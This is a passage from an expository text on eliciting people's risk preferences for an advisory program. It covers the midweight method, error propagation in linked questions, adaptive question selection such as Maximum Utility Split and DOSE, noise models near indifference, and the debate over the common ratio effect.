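The weighted value of the $222 loss equals the value of losing $100. The weighted value of the $444 gain offsets that loss and equals the value of a sure $200. A gain of $200 therefore counts for as much as a loss of $100, which the machine can calculate without estimating the weight of an even chance.

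The researchers tested this on 48 economics students, with imaginary losses of up to 100,000 French francs. In the median data, a gain had to be almost twice as large as a loss to count for as much. The number of loss-averse students depended on the definition. Comparing gains and losses of the same size, the researchers classed 39 students as loss-averse and found a median ratio of 1.69. Near zero, where the function changes slope, the median ratio was 2.54. Only 13 students met the strictest definition, which requires the value function to be steeper everywhere for losses than for gains. A machine that stores the whole function doesn't need to rely on any one of these definitions.

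One consistency check failed. If a gain and a loss have equal value, the chance of winning that makes someone indifferent between taking and refusing a bet between them should not depend on the size of the amounts. The median chance was 52% for the smallest pair and 64% for the largest. Students wanted better odds when more was at stake, which the theory can't explain if the gain and loss in each pair have equal value.

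Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring loss aversion under ambiguity*, later extended parameter-free measurement of loss aversion to events with unknown probabilities.

### The midweight method

Abdellaoui's two-step method needs a long standard sequence to get a detailed weighting function, because each point on the function requires its own step in value. *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2009) describes a method that needs only three amounts equally spaced in value, however many weights are measured.

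Their idea is to start with a lottery that includes the middle amount, then split the chance of that amount between the high amount and the low one. The step up and the step down have the same value. If the client is indifferent to the change, the weight that moved up must therefore equal the weight that moved down. With the amounts $100, $144 and $196 and the client from the earlier example (g = 0.65), it works like this:

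- $144 for sure is as good as a 57% chance of $196 and otherwise $100, so 57% has a weight of 1/2.

- A 57% chance of $144 and otherwise $100 is as good as a 19% chance of $196 and otherwise $100, so 19% has a weight of 1/4.

- A 57% chance of $196 and otherwise $144 is as good as an 86% chance of $196 and otherwise $100, so 86% has a weight of 3/4.

Further questions can halve the remaining intervals in the same way. With n indifferences, the method gives n − 2 points on the weighting function, compared with (n − 1)/2 for Abdellaoui's. Seven points take nine indifferences instead of 15, or 45 choices instead of 75 if each indifference takes five choices, as in van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment. Abdellaoui's method also gives more points on the value function, so the shorter method helps most when the machine mainly needs the weights.

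The experiment had 78 students, of whom 14 gave erratic or mechanical answers. Among the other 64, the median probabilities that received weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 were 29%, 43%, 62%, 82% and 91%. Most students gave too little weight even to fairly small chances, contrary to the usual pattern of too much weight on unlikely events and too little on likely ones. The usual pattern returned in a second experiment, in which 41 students bet on the average temperature in Eindhoven 11 days later without being told any probabilities.

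Van de Kuilen and Wakker conclude that probability weighting is volatile and depends on how researchers measure it. The differences between question formats described in the previous section support this conclusion. A machine should therefore use caution when applying weights from one kind of question to predict choices of another kind.

### How errors carry forward

Linked questions reuse earlier answers, so an error in one answer carries into later ones. Suppose the client with the square-root value function should say $144 but says $154. The next question starts from $154, so even if the client makes no further mistakes, the next three answers will be about $208, $269 and $339 instead of $196, $256 and $324.

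The error grows from $10 to about $15, but its effect on the value function shrinks. The machine gives the three middle amounts values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but their true positions between $100 and $339 are 0.29, 0.52 and 0.76. The values at the ends have no error because the machine sets them to 0 and 1.

Wakker and Deneffe had warned that errors would build up along the sequence, so that the ninth amount would have an error about three times as large as the first. Blavatskyy worked out what happens to the values when every answer contains an independent error. With the ends fixed at 0 and 1, the variance of the value of xᵢ is

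i · (1 − i/n) · s² / w(p)²

where s² is the variance of the error in one comparison. For a sequence of four steps, i · (1 − i/n) is 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the middle of the value function is the least certain part. With ten steps, the factor in the middle rises to 2.5. The formula also favours a probability with a large weight, since w(p) is in the denominator.

Blavatskyy's remedy is to keep the sequence short. The machine uses three equally spaced amounts to find the probability that has a weight of 1/2, which is 57% for the client in the example. After that, a single certainty equivalent gives the midpoint in value between any two amounts. The client's certainty equivalent for a 57% chance of $324 and otherwise $100 is $196, so $196 is the midpoint in value between $100 and $324. The machine chooses both ends of the range and keeps halving the intervals, then measures the remaining weights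 with probability equivalents. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv find their midpoints in the same way.

This procedure gives the smallest total squared error if tradeoff questions are the noisiest, certainty equivalents are the least noisy, and the machine needs enough points. If all the questions are equally noisy and the probability in the tradeoff questions has a weight of at most 1/2, 19 points are enough to guarantee the advantage. The experiments with standard sequences that Blavatskyy lists used at most six steps. For sequences this short, the case for switching depends on tradeoff questions being noisier, and Blavatskyy had only indirect evidence for that, such as participants finding them harder to understand.

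The analysis also covers only random errors. Certainty equivalents bring back the sure option, which can bias answers in ways the tradeoff method avoids. A designer who switches to midpoints risks some bias in exchange for less accumulated noise.

Researchers disagree about how much the accumulated noise matters. Abdellaoui and colleagues replied in 2007 that two studies with similar methods, one by Bleichrodt and Pinto, had examined the problem in detail and found a negligible effect. Kpegli and colleagues are less convinced, because the later steps treat the amounts in the standard sequence as exact. They prefer unlinked certainty equivalents and a statistical model that fits all the answers at once. A small effect on a study's conclusions also gives an adviser little reassurance, since errors that average out across 48 students can still distort the model of a single client.

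A few more questions give some protection against mistaken answers. Van de Kuilen and Wakker measured each of their amounts twice and used the average. Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking a sequence with a different pair of reference outcomes, for example by taking two steps at once. With the mistaken answer of $154, the sequence begins $100, $154, $208, $269. The machine can ask what consolation prize would make a chance of $100 as good as the same chance of $208 with no consolation prize. The client should say about $19, and $16 when asked the same question about $154 and $269. In a correct sequence the two answers would match, so the difference shows that one of the early steps should be checked again.

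### Why a respondent might misreport

Linked questions also give respondents a reason to exaggerate when an experimenter pays out one of the lotteries. An early answer becomes a prize in a later question, so overstating it can improve the later lotteries.

Kpegli and colleagues illustrate this with two linked questions about lotteries with even chances. In the first, the respondent names an amount x₁ that makes (x₁, 0.5; 1) as good as (10, 0.5; 5). In the second, they name an amount x₂ that makes (x₂, 0.5; 1) as good as (x₁, 0.5; 5). The experimenter then picks one of the four lotteries at random and plays it. Since x₁ is a prize in two of them, the respondent has a one in four chance of winning it. Someone whose honest answer is $20 could say $30 and have the same chance of winning $30. Raising x₂ as well would improve another prize without making any prize worse. Anyone who prefers more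 money to less should therefore exaggerate, whatever their attitude to risk.

To exploit the links between questions on purpose, a respondent has to work out how the questions depend on each other. Van de Kuilen and Wakker made that difficult by using bisection. The program took the midpoint of the last remaining range as the answer, so later questions used a number the students had never seen. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students how they had chosen, and none mentioned the links or trying to exploit them. This is only weak evidence that they answered honestly, because people may not admit to a trick, and only one student in each session of about 11 had a choice paid out.

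A more reliable solution is to remove the incentive. Kpegli and colleagues describe a procedure for this called PRINCE, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2019. Before the first question, the experimenter fixes the choice that will count for payment, so no answer can make that choice more valuable.

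## Choosing the next question

The tradeoff and midweight methods fix the plan of an interview in advance, and the client's answers only fill in the amounts. After each answer, a program can instead work out which question would reveal the most about this client and ask it next.

If the program assumes expected utility and the client is known to be risk-averse, a choice between $50 for sure and a 40% chance of $100 reveals nothing, because every risk-averse client takes the $50. An answer is informative only if the program could not predict it, and it is hardest to predict when the current model rates the two options as equally good. The best question is therefore often close to the client's predicted indifference point.

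A program can represent its information about the client either as the set of utility functions that are still possible or as a probability for each one.

### Splitting the largest gap

The simulated adviser of Chen and colleagues uses a method called Maximum Utility Split to choose the sure amount and the chance p of the best outcome for each question:

1. For each outcome, the program finds the highest and the lowest utility that any function in the ambiguity set assigns.

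2. It uses the outcome with the largest gap between the two as the sure amount.

3. It sets p to the midpoint of that gap.

4. It asks the question, removes the functions that conflict with the answer, and starts again.

Suppose that outcomes run from 0 to 1 and that the client's utility function u has u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The function is concave, so it never gets steeper, and its slope is at most 2, so no extra dollar adds more than twice the average utility per dollar. Concavity makes u(x) at least x, and the slope limit makes it at most 2x, up to a maximum of 1. The gap between these bounds is largest at x = 0.5, where the utility lies between 0.5 and 1. The midpoint of that range is 0.75, so the program offers the client a choice between 0.5 for sure and a lottery with a 75% chance of 1 and otherwise 0. Either answer halves the range, to between 0.75 and 1 if the client takes the sure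 amount, or between 0.5 and 0.75 if they take the lottery.

The next question depends on the answer. After the sure amount, the largest gap is still at 0.5, and the program asks about it again with a chance of 87.5%. After the lottery, the largest gaps are at 1/3 and 2/3. If the best outcome is $100, a client who follows expected utility and finds $42 as good as an even chance of $100 would answer like this:

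| Question | Sure amount | Utility before the answer | Chance of $100 | Client takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 0.50 to 1 | 75% | lottery |
| 2 | $33.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 50% | lottery |
| 3 | $66.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 83.3% | lottery |
| 4 | $50.00 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 62.5% | lottery |

The program has now narrowed the utility of $50 to between 0.5 and 0.625. The true value is about 0.58. The largest gap at any outcome has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

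Although the set contains infinitely many functions, the program only needs to check a limited number of amounts in step 1. The lowest possible utilities always form straight lines between the amounts in earlier questions, and the highest ones bend at most once between two neighbouring amounts. The largest gap must therefore be at an earlier amount or at one of these bends. The program can find all of these points by solving a limited number of linear programs, which are optimization problems with only linear constraints.

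Chen and colleagues prove that the ambiguity set eventually shrinks to the client's true utility function. After enough questions, two of the sure amounts must be close together. The earlier of those two questions halved the gap at its own amount, and the slope limit means the gap at the neighbouring amount can't be much larger. The program chose the neighbouring amount because it had the largest gap, so the largest gap must have fallen to little more than half its earlier size. This repeats as the questions continue.

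They also prove a speed limit for the worst case. Before question m, every function left in the set is within

40 · L · log₂(m) / m

of the true one at every outcome, where L is the maximum slope. This guarantee is very loose. Utilities only run from 0 to 1, so with a maximum slope of 2 the formula rules nothing out until about question 770. A designer shouldn't use it to decide how many questions to ask, and doesn't need to, because the program calculates the actual gap at every step.

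The proof assumes that the client follows expected utility, has a concave utility function that doesn't change during the interview, and never makes a mistake. The program also requires the maximum slope as an input. Chen and colleagues extend the method to utility functions that are convex for losses and concave for gains, as in prospect theory. But this extension requires the reference point as an input, and it still assumes that the client weights outcomes by their stated probabilities.

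### Random splits and polyhedral cuts

Maximum Utility Split improves on Random Utility Split, an older method that Chen and colleagues credit to Armbruster and Delage. The older method also sets p to the midpoint of the range, but it picks the sure amount at random. In one example, the maximum slope is 10, so the largest gap is at 0.1. Maximum Utility Split gives the client a choice between a sure 0.1 and a 55% chance of the best outcome, while a random draw leads to a choice between a sure 0.7 and an 85% chance. The client would take the sure amount both times, which removes half of the area between the highest and lowest possible curves in the first case but only a sixth in the second.

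Another version also draws the lottery's two prizes at random and puts the sure amount halfway between them. This can waste many questions. With a maximum slope of 10, for example, one possible function rises to 1 at an outcome of 0.1 and stays flat from there. Most random draws put all the amounts in a question above 0.1, where this function values both options at 1, so any answer is consistent with it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the first 21 questions of this kind failed to rule the function out.

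Polyhedral methods come from marketing, where the unknowns are the weights a customer gives to a product's features. Each choice between two products rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so the remaining weights form a polyhedron. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) explain in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that the standard method is to look for a question that cuts the polyhedron through its centre, roughly at a right angle to its longest axis. A customer with the weights at the centre would find the two products equally attractive, so this is again a question about expected indifference. To apply the method to money, the program divides the range of outcomes at a few breakpoints and treats each rise in utility between neighbouring breakpoints as an unknown weight.

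The polyhedral method's performance depends on the choice of breakpoints. When Chen and colleagues started it with breakpoints at 0.25 and 0.75, the first 31 questions failed to rule out the same extreme function. It did much better with a single breakpoint at 0.1. Maximum Utility Split still narrowed the ambiguity set fastest over 50 questions, and its advantage carried over to a simulated portfolio. The simulated client matched the method's assumptions, since it had a smooth, concave utility function and made no mistakes.

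Better questions take longer to compute. The table shows the total computing time in seconds on a desktop computer.

| Method | 10 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Utility Split | 2.67 | 23.65 | 249.82 |
| Random split | 0.32 | 1.10 | 4.11 |
| Random split with random prizes | 0.56 | 2.15 | 8.37 |
| Polyhedral, breakpoint at 0.1 | 15.57 | 80.13 | 1,058.87 |
| Polyhedral, breakpoints at 0.25 and 0.75 | 17.97 | 104.64 | 6,469.62 |

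Between questions 21 and 40, a client using Maximum Utility Split would wait about 11 seconds for each new question. The wait doesn't matter for an adviser that asks one question every four weeks, but it would be annoying in a live interview.

According to Wei and colleagues, it is not known whether the standard polyhedral method always narrows the possibilities to a single point. Its successive cuts can be almost parallel, which leaves the polyhedron long and thin. Their method works in rounds, each with one cut per unknown weight and all cuts at right angles to each other. They prove that every round shrinks the polyhedron's diameter by at least a constant factor. In their experiments, it did about as well as the standard method for product features and was more stable for the utility of money.

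### Updating a prior

All of these methods permanently discard a function as soon as one answer conflicts with it, whereas a Bayesian program only makes the function less probable. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Bayesian procedure called DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation).

DOSE starts with a list of candidate models. In the simpler of the team's two question sequences, each candidate combines a value for the curvature of the value function, a value for the loss aversion factor λ, and a value for μ, which measures how consistently the person chooses. Every candidate has a prior probability. It also predicts how likely the person is to choose either option in any question, using a logit rule:

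P(lottery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ · (V(lottery) − V(sure amount))))

After each answer, DOSE multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

To choose a question, DOSE calculates how much the answer is likely to change these probabilities. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, give the formula for the expected information from a question:

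Σₖ pₖ · Σₐ lₖ(a) · log(lₖ(a) / m(a))

Here pₖ is the current probability of candidate k, lₖ(a) is the probability of answer a under that candidate, and m(a) is the average of lₖ(a) over all candidates, weighted by pₖ. A question scores high if the candidates make confident predictions that contradict each other.

Suppose there are only two candidates, λ = 1 and λ = 2, and they are equally likely. In both, value is proportional to money and μ is 1. The program can offer three bets with even chances, and the person can accept or refuse each. The last column uses logarithms to base 2, so an answer that identified the correct candidate with certainty would give 1 bit of information.

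| Bet | Chance of accepting if λ = 1 | Chance of accepting if λ = 2 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $12 or lose $8 | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Win $12 or lose $2 | 99% | 98% | 0.002 bits |
| Win 12 cents or lose 8 cents | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.00007 bits |

The program can't predict whether the person will accept the first bet or the last, since the average chance is 50% for both. But with stakes of a few cents, the person would choose almost at random under either candidate, so the program can't use the answer to tell the candidates apart. A bet with an average chance near 50% is a good question only if the candidates disagree about what the person will choose.

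If the person accepts the $12 bet, the probability of λ = 1 rises from 50% to 88%. If they then refuse a nearly identical bet, it falls back to about 50%, so a later answer can offset a mistaken one.

The online survey could not run these calculations between questions, so the team worked out every possible path in advance and stored the result as a tree. Twenty questions with a detailed prior would have needed more than 500,000 paths, so the team used a coarse prior to choose the questions and a finer one to calculate the final estimates. In the 10-question version, the first four questions involved only gains, to estimate the curvature before introducing losses.

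Adaptive questions, like linked ones, can tempt people to exaggerate. Chapman and colleagues made the pattern harder to notice by limiting the prizes in every second question of the 10-question version. An experimenter can remove more of the incentive by choosing the question that counts for payment at the end, drawing it from all possible questions, including those the person hasn't answered yet.

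### Accuracy and stability

Chapman and colleagues measured how much choosing the questions improves DOSE, using data from 120 laboratory participants who had each answered 140 questions. They let DOSE pick 20 of these questions for each person, and found that the 20 answers contained most of the information in all 140.

They then simulated 10,000 people with a similar spread of preferences. The estimates from DOSE were at least twice as close to the true values as those from choice lists or from a method in which people pick one lottery from a menu. This comparison somewhat favours DOSE, because each simulated person had a true curvature and λ to estimate, while real people may not fit the formula.

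The team also gave DOSE to a representative sample of 2,000 people in the United States, and again to the same people six months later. Its estimates of risk preferences were more stable than those from choice lists. Choice-list estimates were less stable for people who chose inconsistently, while DOSE estimates were equally stable for everyone. This suggests that some apparent changes in preferences are measurement errors. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) confirms the gains in accuracy, stability and speed.

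The survey's most surprising result is that about 53% of the sample gave losses less weight than equal gains (λ below 1). The researchers call these people loss-tolerant. The median λ was 0.98, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 in earlier studies, most of which used students. In eight laboratory studies, only 22% of participants on average were loss-tolerant.

The method doesn't seem to explain the difference. When other researchers used DOSE with 439 people, mostly students, only 10% were loss-tolerant and the median λ was 1.99. In the national sample, loss aversion was more common among people who were younger, more educated or had higher cognitive ability. Among the 101 college-educated people under 35, the median λ was 1.75.

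The raw choices support the same conclusion. In the 20-question version, more than 64% of the national sample accepted at least one bet that would lose money on average, compared with 35% of students. A single acceptance could be a mistake, and DOSE offers the worst bets only to people who have already accepted other bad ones. But choice lists, which don't adapt, also classed between 39% and 62% of people as loss-tolerant, excluding those whose answers gave no usable estimate.

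A program whose prior for λ was concentrated near Tversky and Kahneman's median of 2.25 would be wrong about a large part of the public and would need more answers from those people to correct its estimate. Chapman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving equal probability to a wide range of values.

### Adding probability weighting

The lotteries in both DOSE sequences used only 50-50 chances, so the answers can't show how a person's weights change with probability. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues designed a similar method that also estimates Prelec's weighting function. It varies the chance of the larger prize between 10% and 90%.

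Their program uses a different rule to choose questions. After each answer, it finds the most probable combination of the three parameters (curvature, loss aversion and the exponent of the weighting function) and measures how sharply the probability falls as the parameters move away from this peak. A sharper peak means less uncertainty, so the program picks the pair of lotteries that should sharpen the peak the most. Unlike DOSE, the method doesn't need a list of candidate parameter combinations, because the parameters can take any value within a range.

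Once everyone has finished, a statistical model estimates all the participants' parameters together. It pulls each person's estimates towards the group average, which helps when someone has answered only a few questions.

Toubia and colleagues tested the adaptive method online against three choice lists. Everyone first stated how much they would pay for eight lotteries. Then 125 people answered 16 adaptive questions and 128 filled in the lists. The adaptive method predicted the stated prices significantly better, and both methods took about three minutes.

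It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the questions. The adaptive group's estimates also drew on the group average, whereas the lists were designed so that each person's parameters could be calculated directly from three switching points. In a parallel test on preferences between earlier and later payments, the researchers used the same statistical model for both groups. The two methods predicted equally well, but the adaptive one needed 20 choices instead of 75. Choosing questions well seems to save respondents time more reliably than it improves predictions.

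### Mistakes and assumptions

Maximum Utility Split needs no formula for the utility function, but like bisection, it can't recover from a wrong answer. If the client in the earlier example accidentally takes the $50 in the first question, the program records that u(50) is at least 0.75, when the true value is about 0.58, and removes the true function from the set. No later answer can contradict this, because each question splits a range in which both halves fit the earlier answers.

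If the client has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each question, there is about a 60% chance that the true function has not been ruled out after ten questions. If the chance of a mistake is 20%, this falls to 11%. Wei and colleagues describe two ways to make such methods more tolerant of mistakes. Bertsimas and O'Hair let the program treat a limited number of past answers as wrong, and Chen and Liu fit a concave function without a set formula to answers that contain random errors.

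DOSE and the method of Toubia and colleagues allow for mistaken answers, but they rely on a formula and a prior. If the prior gives a value of λ zero probability, no number of answers can raise it. If the formula has the wrong shape, more answers narrow the parameter estimates of a model that doesn't fit the client. Chapman and colleagues report that their results hold under several other formulas, including ones with different curvatures for gains and losses.

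Both approaches can also miss evidence against their own assumptions, because they avoid questions that seem to have an obvious answer. Maximum Utility Split would never offer $20 for sure against a 15% chance of $100, because every concave utility function favours the $20. But a client with v(x) = x and Prelec's weights at g = 0.65 values that chance at about $22 and would take it. A few fixed questions outside the range that is informative under the model could reveal preferences that the program would otherwise miss.

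For an interview with a real person, the Bayesian approach is safer because people make mistakes and a designer can test a formula afterwards by comparing it with others on the same answers. The evidence for it is also stronger. Thousands of people have answered questions chosen this way, while Chen and colleagues tested their method only on simulated clients who never made mistakes. Maximum Utility Split is more attractive when the shape of the utility function is the main unknown and the program can repeat important questions.

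### The cost of close questions

Shubatt and Yang's data on repeated problems show that the questions that seem most informative in theory are also the hardest to answer reliably.

The problem grows as the program learns. At first, its estimate of the client's indifference point is rough, so most questions fall some distance from the real one and are fairly easy to answer. Later questions fall closer to it and are harder. In the logit example with μ = 1, a person picks the worse option 12% of the time when the values differ by 2, but 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The expected information from a question that separates two equally likely candidates falls from 0.47 bits to 0.04, so the program would need about eleven of the harder questions to learn as much as from one of the easier ones.

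As with bisection, though, a late mistake causes a smaller error. If the client wrongly takes the $50 in the fourth question of the earlier table, the program concludes that u(50) is at least 0.625. This is only about 0.04 too high, compared with 0.17 after the same mistake in the first question. Early answers are therefore most worth checking, even though they are less likely to be wrong.

Close questions also reveal little about how careful the client is, because near indifference even a careful person chooses almost at random. To estimate μ, the program needs some easier questions, where a careful client nearly always picks the option they prefer and a careless one does so less often. DOSE can choose such questions by itself, because μ is one of the parameters it estimates. A program that treats the client's consistency as known, or assumes perfect answers, won't select them for this purpose,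 so the designer has to add them by hand.

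## Noise in answers near indifference

If even careful people choose almost at random near indifference, a single switch from the lottery to the sure amount can't show exactly where the indifference point is. Mosteller and Nogee allowed for this in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951) by treating two options as equally good if a person chose each half the time, as Woodford explains in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022).

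Suppose a logit rule describes the choices of the client who values money in proportion to its amount but weights an even chance as 42%, and that μ, the sensitivity to differences in value, is 0.2. This client takes an even chance of $100 over a sure $37.50 about 71% of the time, over a sure $42 half the time, and over a sure $50 about 17% of the time.

Measuring the halfway point directly takes many repeated choices. Even if a program offered the choice at $42 a hundred times, the share of lottery choices would typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points. For this client, the estimated indifference point would then be off by about $1.

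### How often people repeat a choice

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites measurements by Hey in which people repeated their risky choices about 75–85% of the time on average. This is close to the 70–84% in Shubatt and Yang's data.

Repeating a choice is not the same as getting it right, since a person can make the same mistake twice. If q is the chance of choosing the option they really prefer, and errors are independent and equally likely on every question, the chance of giving the same answer twice is:

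q² + (1 − q)²

For a repetition rate of 80%, the chance q that any one answer is right is about 0.89. Bisection needs seven right answers in a row, which has a chance of q⁷, or about 43%. That chance is 33% for a repetition rate of 75% and 55% for a rate of 85%.

Real people make errors more often on some questions than on others. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students make the same choices 11 times each, with other choices in between. For the 12 pairs of lotteries that mattered most to the study, students gave the same answer all 11 times in 42% of cases. If they had answered every question with 89% accuracy, this would have happened only 27% of the time. The students may have been more careful than average, but the result also makes sense if some choices were easy for them and others were close.

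### Why errors cluster near indifference

A person's impression of how good an option is varies a little from moment to moment. Even a small variation can change which option seems best when the options are nearly equal, but this rarely happens when one is much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point to more than a century of experiments in which people made more mistakes, and took longer, when comparing things that were more alike.

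Bisection leads straight into this region. The table shows the seven choices from the earlier example, for the client with μ = 0.2.

| Choice | Sure amount | Distance from $42 | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $8.00 | 83% |
| 2 | $25.00 | $17.00 | 97% |
| 3 | $37.50 | $4.50 | 71% |
| 4 | $43.75 | $1.75 | 59% |
| 5 | $40.63 | $1.38 | 57% |
| 6 | $42.19 | $0.19 | 51% |
| 7 | $41.41 | $0.59 | 53% |

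The client gets all seven answers right only about 5% of the time, far less than 43%, but most of the mistakes come late and have little effect on the estimate. If the first three answers are right, which happens 57% of the time, the estimate will be between $37.50 and $50 however the client answers the rest.

### Two models of noise

To learn from inconsistent answers, a machine needs a model of what causes the inconsistency. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares several such models. The two most relevant here both start from expected utility.

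The first adds a random error to a fixed utility. The person has one utility function, but misjudges the total for each lottery by a random amount. The chance of choosing lottery A over lottery B is then:

P(A over B) = F(EU(A) − EU(B))

The curve F rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two expected utilities are the same. The logit rule is one example.

In the second model, known as random expected utility, the utility function itself varies. Each time the person chooses, they draw a new utility function and apply it without error. For a chance p of x and a chance q of y, with nothing otherwise:

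P(x over y) = Pr(p · [u(x) + e(x)] > q · [u(y) + e(y)])

Here e(x) and e(y) are the random parts of the two utilities.

The models make different predictions when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Suppose that a client chooses a sure $50 over a 50% chance of $100 80% of the time. The program then divides both chances by four, offering a choice between a 25% chance of $50 and a 12.5% chance of $100. In the first model, the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, but the errors are as large as before, so under a logit rule the client picks the $50 lottery only 59% of the time. In the second model, the factor appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the client still picks the $50 lottery 80% of the time.

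Now suppose the client's answers are 80% and 59%. A machine that uses the first model concludes that the client follows expected utility and makes mistakes, while one that uses the second has to reject expected utility and may add a probability weighting function to explain the drop. The two machines will predict different choices from the same answers.

With μ = 0.2, the logit rule implies that our client would take $41 over $42 about 45% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid count this kind of result against the logit rule and prefer random expected utility as the noisy version of the theory. But if more money always has more utility, random expected utility implies that nobody ever takes $41 over $42. People do slip, as some of Wakker and Deneffe's participants did, so a realistic noise rule probably needs both varying tastes and occasional slips.

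### Noise that moves the indifference point

With symmetric errors, both models keep the 50-50 point where the person's typical utility function implies indifference, so enough repetitions would reveal that point. Woodford describes a third possibility, in which noise enters earlier, as the person perceives the amounts, and shifts the 50-50 point.

In a model by Khaw and colleagues, people have only a rough impression of each amount. They correct for this by adjusting their impression towards the amounts they expect to see, then choose the option with the higher average payout. The adjustment shrinks the apparent difference between a large prize and a small sure amount, which makes the lottery look worse. The person is equally likely to take a chance p of X or a sure amount C when:

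X / C = (1/p)^(1 + ν²/σ²)

Here ν is the size of the noise and σ is the spread of the amounts the person expects, both on a logarithmic scale. Without noise, an even chance of $100 is worth $50 to this person. With the values Woodford fits to Mosteller and Nogee's data (ν = 0.07, σ = 0.26), it is worth about $47.50. If the noise is half as large as the spread, it is worth $42, the same as for our client, even though this person aims for the highest average payout.

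The model implies that people who choose more randomly should also look more risk-averse, and Khaw and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two. Enke and Graeber tested a similar idea by making probabilities harder to work out, and people's certainty equivalents moved further from the average payout. Asking the same question again wouldn't remove such a bias, but stating the amounts and chances as simply as possible should reduce it.

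### The common ratio dispute

Economists disagree about how much of the best-known evidence against expected utility is really noise. The common ratio effect occurs when people prefer a sure amount to a riskier, larger prize, but prefer the larger prize once all the chances of winning have shrunk by the same factor. Prelec's $300,000 example is one case. In the standard version, from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), people make two choices:

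- A: $3,000 for sure, or B: an 80% chance of $4,000

- C: a 25% chance of $3,000, or D: a 20% chance of $4,000

In their experiment, 80% of participants chose A over B, but 65% chose D over C. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, because C and D are the same as A and B with the chances of winning divided by four.

A drop in the safer option's popularity proves little by itself, because random errors can produce one even in people who follow expected utility, as in the example with 80% and 59%. But these errors only pull the shares towards 50%, so they don't explain why the majority preference reversed in Kahneman and Tversky's study.

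McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that choices like these reveal little without strong assumptions about noise. They consider groups with mixed preferences, and assume only that each person picks their preferred option at least half the time. Under this assumption, even the 1979 result is compatible with expected utility. Suppose 60% of the group prefer A and C. They always choose A, but choose C only half the time. The other 40% prefer B and D, but mistakenly choose A half the time and C one time in eight. The group then chooses A 80% of the time and D 65% of the time.

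Their solution is to use the paired valuations mentioned earlier, which are the sure amount that is as good as B and the prize that, at a 25% chance, is as good as D. These valuations, collected from 900 online participants, gave no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. When the same people made paired choices, noise could produce the common ratio effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

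#### Are valuations the biased test?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations are also biased. Errors may be symmetric in utility, but a curved utility function makes them asymmetric in dollars. Consider a client with u(x) = x^0.8, where x is in units of $100, who misjudges every expected utility by 0.1, half the time too high and half the time too low. An even chance of $100 has a utility of 0.5, so the client values it at $32 or $53, about $42 on average. When all chances are divided by four, the error stays the same size but the utilities are a quarter as large, so the client states a prize of about $6 or $88, about $47 on average. This looks like a common ratio effect, although the client follows expected utility exactly.

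They prove that with the right curvature and symmetric errors, expected utility can produce any pair of average valuations if B's chance of winning is above 50%. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged the problem with averages and also compared how often one valuation was higher than the other. Curvature doesn't affect that comparison, but the comparison can still go wrong if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

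This example shows that valuations can mislead, but not that they hid an effect in the experiment, because the bias here creates a common ratio effect instead of hiding one. The bias would push the averages the other way only if the errors in the second question were less than a quarter as large as those in the first.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test of choices, which counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% passed this test and 7% showed the reverse pattern. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, each pattern appeared in 10% of cases.

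They also show that a test can be too weak to reject a wrong model. They simulated people who followed prospect theory and made random errors, then checked whether the choices were compatible with expected utility. The test that allows for mixed groups and almost any errors rejected expected utility in three of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

The majority test is safe for one person with symmetric errors, but most of the experiments compare groups. Suppose that everyone in a group follows expected utility with a logit rule. 55% prefer A and choose it 95% of the time, while 45% prefer B so strongly (a difference of 10 on the logit scale) that they practically always choose it. A gets 52% of the choices. When the chances shrink to a quarter, those with the strong preference still choose D fairly consistently, but those who prefer C choose it only 68% of the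 time. C gets 41%, so the majority switches even though nobody has a common ratio preference. Narrow majorities are therefore weak evidence of such a preference. A large switch is harder to explain this way. If 80% choose A, no mix of such people can bring C below about 56%, and Kahneman and Tversky observed 35%.

#### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that the earlier choice data couldn't settle the question. They separate preferences from noise by also measuring how long each choice takes, since people decide faster when their preference is stronger. A student reveals a preference for A over B if, at every time limit t:

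p(A) · F_A(t) ≥ p(B) · F_B(t)

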